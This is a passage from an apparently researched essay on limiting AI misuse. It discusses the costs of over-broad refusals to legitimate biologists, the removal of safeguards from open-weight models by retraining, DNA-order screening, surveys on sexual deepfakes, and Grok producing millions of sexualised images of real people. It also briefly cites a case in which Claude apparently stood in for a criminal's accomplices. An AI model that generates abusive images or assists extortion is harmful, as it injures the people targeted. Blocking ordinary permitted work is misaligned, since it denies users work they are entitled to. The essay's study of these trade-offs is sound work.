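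An independent researcher or a student may have a good reason to use the model but no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

### What legitimate users lose

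The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much a company may restrict ordinary use to stop a few people. Anthropic found in tests that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, so it redirected almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users complained of harmless requests triggering the safeguards and of sessions stopping halfway through a task.

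In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that reduced these biology-related transfers by about 85% in testing. Anthropic did not say how many of the original or remaining transfers involved harmless requests, so the figure is not an error rate. Fable 5 still transferred questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

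Anthropic defended the broad restrictions by saying they let it release the model for other purposes weeks or months earlier. By that reasoning, biologists didn't lose anything they would otherwise have had at the time, and everyone else gained. A person whose request goes to Opus 5 still gets an answer, so they lose much less than someone whose account is closed by mistake.

Other published figures look much smaller. In a sample of ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected that another set of restrictions, on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic did not at first tell users when these restrictions applied. It later apologised, made them visible and warned of more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

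Averages like these can hide a heavy burden on a small group, much as average refusal rates hide committed misusers. Suppose that one conversation in 200 is about professional biology and that a classifier wrongly blocks half of those. These errors would affect only 0.25% of all conversations, but the biologists would find the model almost useless. Companies would show this burden more clearly if they reported wrongful refusals by profession or subject.

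Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated people is impractical. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but a skilled person can use an open-weight model instead. Rescorla would rather focus on limiting the consequences of misuse. If this is right, designing for the worst user burdens honest people most, because the worst user will use another model.

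This objection is strongest against safeguards meant to stop experts and governments, and weaker against those meant to stop a science graduate who could not make an open-weight model do what a hosted one does. Righetti's AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, most of them from attacks by people without a doctorate. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save about 1,200 expected lives a year. Slower medical research could plausibly cause as many deaths, but neither number is well known, so people who agree about the principle can still disagree about a particular classifier.

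### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers, account closures and identity checks all depend on the company running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can make a thousand attempts in private without the risk of losing an account. That person can also retrain the model, so its original refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will behave afterward.

Evaluators therefore need to know what an open-weight model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Goldstein and Sastry suggest training the model to do the dangerous task and seeing whether it succeeds. If it still fails, it is unlikely to succeed without that training. Developers should run this test before releasing a model because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

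The best open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026 Rescorla estimated that the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, had historically lagged the best closed models by about six months to a year on general benchmarks. He noted, however, that some recent ones were competitive on certain tasks.

With a lag of that length, an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5 would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. General benchmarks don't measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so the lag for that ability could be longer or shorter. A developer could also leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training, which might keep the model behind in that ability even as it caught up in others.

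Safeguards on closed models may therefore only delay a committed misuser. The delay still helps if defenders use it well. A software company can find and fix flaws with the best closed model before criminals have an equally good open-weight one. The same delay may help less in biology, where preparing for a new disease can take years. It would still keep attackers one step behind each new generation of models, and that gap could be large if models are improving quickly.

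The frameworks compare new models with fixed baselines, so a closed model doesn't look harmless just because open-weight models offer similar help. OpenAI compares its models' help with the tools of 2021, and for new weapons Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If they used the latest open-weight model as the baseline, each release would make the next seem less dangerous, even as attackers became more capable. But a fixed baseline doesn't measure how much risk a safeguard removes once people can get similar help elsewhere, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether to block a question.

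### Screening DNA orders

Some defences work regardless of which model a person used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have shared a procedure for both checks since 2009.

DNA synthesis is a chokepoint, and screening there makes repeated attempts expensive again. Each order costs money and needs a name and a delivery address, so nobody can place a thousand overnight without attracting attention. Honest customers may have to answer a few questions, but students can still ask an AI system about virology. Screening doesn't help against cyberattacks, chemical weapons or pathogens that people obtain in other ways, and it may miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't closely resemble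 a known one.

Whether a determined user succeeds also depends on the least careful supplier. Suppose that 19 of 20 suppliers screen perfectly and one doesn't screen at all. Someone who tries them one by one will reach the careless one within 20 orders. If the first refusal alerted the police and every other supplier, that person would have only a one-in-20 chance of success, because they would have to pick the careless supplier first.

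## Surveys and experiments on social norms

Social norms directly restrain only people who mind disapproval, whereas screening DNA orders can also stop a customer who has no conscience. In the invented example, persuading half the casual misusers to stop cut automated harm by only 0.5%. Whether real cases are similar depends on how much of the harm comes from people who care what others think.

### What people think of sexual deepfakes

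Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, are a useful test because researchers have asked the same people what they think of them and whether they have made any. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the statement that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a fake video of them without permission. The median answer was 1 in every country. Only 1.8% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake pornography video, and 1.0% said they had made one.

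Disapproval, ignorance and effort may all help explain why so few people made deepfake pornography. About 72% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the phrase. Watching takes less effort than making, and 6.2% had watched deepfakes of celebrities. But respondents also thought that watching deserved the least punishment, so the survey can't separate the effects of disapproval and effort.

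Young Americans gave similar answers in a survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 84% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 thought deepfake nudes harm the person shown, while 9% thought they do not. Only 2%, or 24 people, said they had made one of somebody else. Their reasons included curiosity, sexual excitement, revenge on a bully and a dare. Someone who acts on a dare is following the norm of a few friends, and might not have done it if those friends had admired different things. These answers illustrate motives, but 24 people are too few to show how common each one is.

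Some people who consider sexual deepfakes harmful still don't object to them. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, in which 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. Yet about a quarter accepted, or felt neutral about, viewing, sharing, making or selling them without the consent of the person shown. Men under 45 and people with misogynistic views were more likely to find these acts acceptable. Only 14% of respondents knew the current law.

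A quarter of the population is far more than the 1% or so who reported making a deepfake in the ten-country survey. The two surveys covered different places and years, but the gap is so wide that something other than disapproval must be holding back most of the people who don't object. They may have no interest in making one, find it too much trouble or fear getting caught. Those held back only by the trouble are the most likely to start once making one takes no effort.

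Published results mostly compare attitudes across broad groups, rather than showing whether people who make deepfakes disapprove of them less than others do. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, men thought deepfake pornography less deserving of punishment than women did, and 1.5% of men said they had made some, compared with 0.6% of women. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a report in which three-quarters of people who used deepfake pornography felt no guilt about it. Both findings suggest that norms influence the people involved less, although some may have stopped feeling guilty only after they became involved.

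### What self-reports miss

Surveys of this kind can produce very different results. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025, about three months after Thorn's survey. Of these, 36% said someone had made a sexual AI image of them without their consent, compared with 6% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey. Steel also found that 55% had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves, mostly once or a few times.

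Teenagers' behavior can't have changed that much in three months, so the difference probably lies in the questions and the samples. Steel's team showed the questionnaire to 9,098 parents, and only 967 let their children take part. Those families may be unusually open about sex or technology. Steel also excluded 264 participants who gave an age outside the target range, which suggests that the panel's records or some of the answers were unreliable. If the 36% figure were right, making such images would be common among teenagers, and the restraint of ordinary teenagers would matter a great deal. Thorn's figure fits better with a small group of offenders, but neither survey shows how many people made the images.

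When a behavior is rare, a few careless or joking answers can produce much of the reported total. Suppose that 0.5% of adults have made a deepfake and that one in 200 of the others ticks the wrong box. The survey would report 1.0%, twice the true figure. Lying lowers the figure, since people have good reason to hide what they have done. Surveys of victims also undercount. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which covers several countries, points out that many people never learn that an image of them exists.

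Asking people about acquaintances instead of themselves reduces some of the embarrassment. In Thorn's survey, 7% said they knew someone who had made a deepfake nude of another person while both were under 18, more than three times the share who admitted making one of anyone. But dozens of these answers can refer to the same well-known classmate. If each respondent knew 100 people well enough to hear about it, about one known maker in every 1,400 people would be enough to produce the 7% figure. There could also be many more makers whom nobody has found out about.

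All these surveys count people rather than images, so someone who has made one deepfake and someone who has made 5,000 both answer yes. To find out how concentrated the harm is, researchers need records of what each person made.

### Grok in January 2026

In December 2025 xAI let people on X ask its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs. Users soon filled the site with requests to undress women, and sometimes children. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that over nine days at least 1.8 million of Grok's images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, based on a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The center calculated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children.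 The two estimates count different things, and it is impossible to tell from an image alone whether the person in it consented.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 such images an hour over one day in early January. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Public attitudes can't have changed much since the English and Welsh survey the previous spring, but making a fake now took much less effort.

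The number of people who made these images is much less clear. Three million images could have come from 30,000 people who made a hundred each or from three million people who made one each. Even a million people would be well under 1% of X's users, so the typical user almost certainly made none. The main uncertainty is how the harm divides between casual and committed misusers.

The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, examined posts from 7 January. Its report *Grok’d* attributes a substantial part of the abuse to prolific posters and singles out twenty of the worst repeat offenders. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes an established abuser on Telegram who thought there were too many newcomers, and who complained that people making fakes openly under women's posts would ruin it for everyone and should keep to private groups.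 This complaint is anecdotal, but we would expect it if easy access had brought in many casual misusers.

Fontana and colleagues sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and confirmed 1,526 cases in which a user requested an intimate image of a real person and got one. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person shown. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those in the sample who had asked Grok for any image.

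| | People | Cases | Share of cases | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% | 34 |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 | 548 | 36% | 3.4 |
| One case only | 669 | 669 | 44% | 1 |

This distribution has a tail, but it is much weaker than the claim requires. Stopping half the people with one case would have cut the total by 22%, slightly more than banning the nine most active people from X. Output was far less unequal than in the invented example, perhaps because these people typed each request by hand.

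The sample probably makes the harm look less concentrated than it was. If the researchers captured one conversation in ten, someone who made ten images would on average appear once and look like a casual misuser. The researchers also couldn't see private use, which the most determined people may prefer. On the other hand, X had by then limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, which should have removed some of the most casual misusers. These figures therefore count against a strong version of the claim, but they don't show who did most of the harm in January.

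A survey could easily miss the most active people. The nine most active were 0.045% of the 19,998 who had asked for an image. At that rate, a survey of 1,200 such people would include, on average, about 0.5 people that active.

### What reduced the Grok images

X acted under pressure from governments. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that some governments threatened to suspend X and Grok. On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced a block on editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos.

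All the cases that Fontana and colleagues found came after these limits, so the block clearly failed in some cases. These cases made up about 3% of the conversations in which Grok produced an image, compared with 41% or 65% of images in the two January estimates. Much of the difference may come from definitions, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. They had no comparable figures from before the limits and don't claim to have measured a fall. CIR nevertheless concluded that even basic safeguards can reduce this abuse.

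Disapproval mattered in this episode mainly because it reached people who could change the tool. Public anger gave governments a reason to act, and governments gave X a reason to add a safeguard, which also restrained people who didn't share that anger. There is no evidence that many of the people making the images felt ashamed and stopped.

### A few people share most false news

Researchers who study false news can count every post in their samples, so they can see the most extreme users more clearly. Grinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records. About 16 of these people, or 0.1%, shared around 80% of the links to fake news sites. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, followed 664,391 voters during the 2020 election and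 found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the first result was a fluke.

Sharing a link takes one click, so its marginal cost was close to zero long before language models could write articles. The 2,107 supersharers were more often women, older and Republican than other users, and they seem to have worked mostly by hand, retweeting repeatedly. They don't look much like criminals, and many probably believed what they shared and thought they were helping their neighbours. The people who cause the most harm are therefore not necessarily the most malicious.

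An appeal to accuracy can't achieve much if the supersharers ignore it. If a campaign persuaded everyone else to share 5% less false news, the total would fall by 1%, because they account for only a fifth of it. The same 5% reduction among the 2,107 supersharers alone would cut the total by 4%.

### Prompts, lessons and public rebukes

An accuracy prompt is a short message that gets people thinking about whether news is true. In *Shifting Attention to Accuracy Can Reduce Misinformation Online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues sent an accuracy prompt to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The message asked them to judge the accuracy of a single nonpolitical headline. Over the next day, the average quality of the news sources they shared rose slightly. Reminders of a norm can therefore influence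 people who have already broken it.

Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy prompts on a far larger scale in *Reducing Misinformation Sharing at Scale Using Digital Accuracy Prompt Ads*. Their Facebook experiment included 33 million people. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, the ads reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. In a similar experiment on Twitter, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%.

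That measure would look much the same whether the heaviest sharers had halved their output or ignored the advertisements completely. It counts a person who goes from sharing one false story a week to none as a success, and a person who cuts back from forty a day to twenty as a failure, even though the second person removes far more false news. Researchers could tell the difference by reporting the effect on the number of false links separately for people with different sharing habits. They would need a very large experiment, since a sample of 5,000 ordinary voters would include only about 16 supersharers.

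Media literacy lessons have mixed results even with ordinary people. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), Badrinathan describes an experiment with 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar, some of whom received an hour-long lesson at home on spotting false stories. On average, the lesson didn't make them significantly better at it, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side. The people most attached to a cause, who are more likely to share stories about it, may therefore be the hardest to teach.

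Direct criticism can backfire too. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues used accounts they controlled to reply politely to people who had posted false political stories and link to a correction. Over the following day, the people they corrected shared news from slightly lower-quality sources and used more toxic language.

Who delivers the criticism seems to matter. Munger (2017), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, used automated accounts to rebuke white men who had directed a racist slur at other Twitter users. The men used the slur less afterward if the rebuke came from an account that appeared to belong to a white man with many followers. Norms can therefore influence some abusive users, not only typical people. But the experiment was small, and using a slur less often is a much smaller change than giving up a profitable fraud.

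Removing heavy sharers avoids having to persuade them. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts. McCabe and colleagues (2024) found in *Post-January 6th Deplatforming Reduced the Reach of Misinformation on Twitter* that misinformation fell afterward, including among people who had followed the suspended accounts. They couldn't determine how much of the fall the suspensions caused, because the attack itself was changing what people posted.

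### Scientists who accept a duty and rarely act on it

When a single act can cause the harm, the important norms are those of the people with the skills to commit it. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 life scientists at a leading American university, asking different participants about different risks. Of those asked about deliberate misuse, 82% agreed at least slightly that they had a responsibility, even if only an unofficial one, to consider it in their own work.

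Greene and colleagues asked participants how often a typical scientist in the field should think about deliberate misuse, and how often they did so themselves. Only one of 24 students, postdocs and staff and one of seven faculty members met their own standard. The non-faculty most often answered that they had never, or almost never, considered misuse. About 70% of those asked about laboratory accidents had been trained on them, but only 13% of those asked about misuse had been trained on it.

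The groups were tiny, and most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, so thinking about misuse once a decade may have been reasonable for some of them. Still, the survey shows a weakness in norms-based defences: even well-meaning people can agree with a norm and forget about it. Training might change that, which is a reason to think typical scientists could contribute more than they do now.

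Swiss scientists showed a similar mix of goodwill and doubt. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions with 46 scientists from more than 30 institutes. Most believed their duty to society went beyond the law, but most also questioned whether a code of conduct would be useful, and many asked how anyone could enforce it. Only one institute reportedly had its own guidelines on responsible behavior.

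Neither study can measure how many scientists would misuse their skills. Someone who intended to would presumably give the same answers as everyone else, and a survey of 127 people would be very unlikely to include such a person. If attempts are as rare as Righetti assumes, norms could be deterring almost everyone, and the remaining danger would still come from the person they didn't deter.

### Reaching the tail through other people

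A committed misuser may not care what others think but may still need their help or their silence. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), by the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, examined 67 averted plots to attack American schools. Most came to light because the plotters had talked or written about their plans, and other students often noticed and reported it. The plotters were among the most committed misusers, and the norm that mattered was their classmates' belief that one should report such plans.

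This collection of averted plots can't show how often reporting works, because it includes only plots that somebody noticed. An earlier Secret Service study of 41 attacks that went ahead found that most of the attackers had also revealed their intentions. Some of the people who knew said nothing. Teaching typical students to speak up could therefore prevent attacks even if it changed no attacker's mind.

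Skilled people can also refuse to take part. One scientist who spoke to Oeschger and Jenal had declined an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse, and another had been involved in a case of suspected misuse. Two incidents among 46 people aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, and the scientist who declined may have been wrong about the risk. But a refusal can stop a project whose leader has no scruples, if nobody else with the same skills agrees to help.

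AI may weaken this defence by making accomplices unnecessary. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 20% chance of reporting it. A plot that needs five helpers then has a 33% chance of staying secret, and a plot that needs one has an 80% chance. If a plot needs no helpers, its secrecy depends entirely on the plotter keeping quiet. In the Claude extortion case, any of the accomplices the model replaced might have talked. A company that runs an AI system can provide some of the same protection if its model refuses and its staff investigate, but no one does this for an open-weight model on a private computer.

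Firms can decline to supply a tool, and many do. Brandie Nonnecke of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg that other leading chatbots restrict sexualised images of real people more than Grok does, according to The Star. Law and fear of bad publicity probably explain much of this restraint, but both depend partly on what ordinary people will tolerate, so customers who would never make a deepfake can make it harder for others to make one.

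As with DNA orders, one lax supplier can undo much of this protection, and in January that supplier was xAI. Specialist communities may be even harder to influence. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new US law did not suppress activity on three forums where people made fake intimate images.
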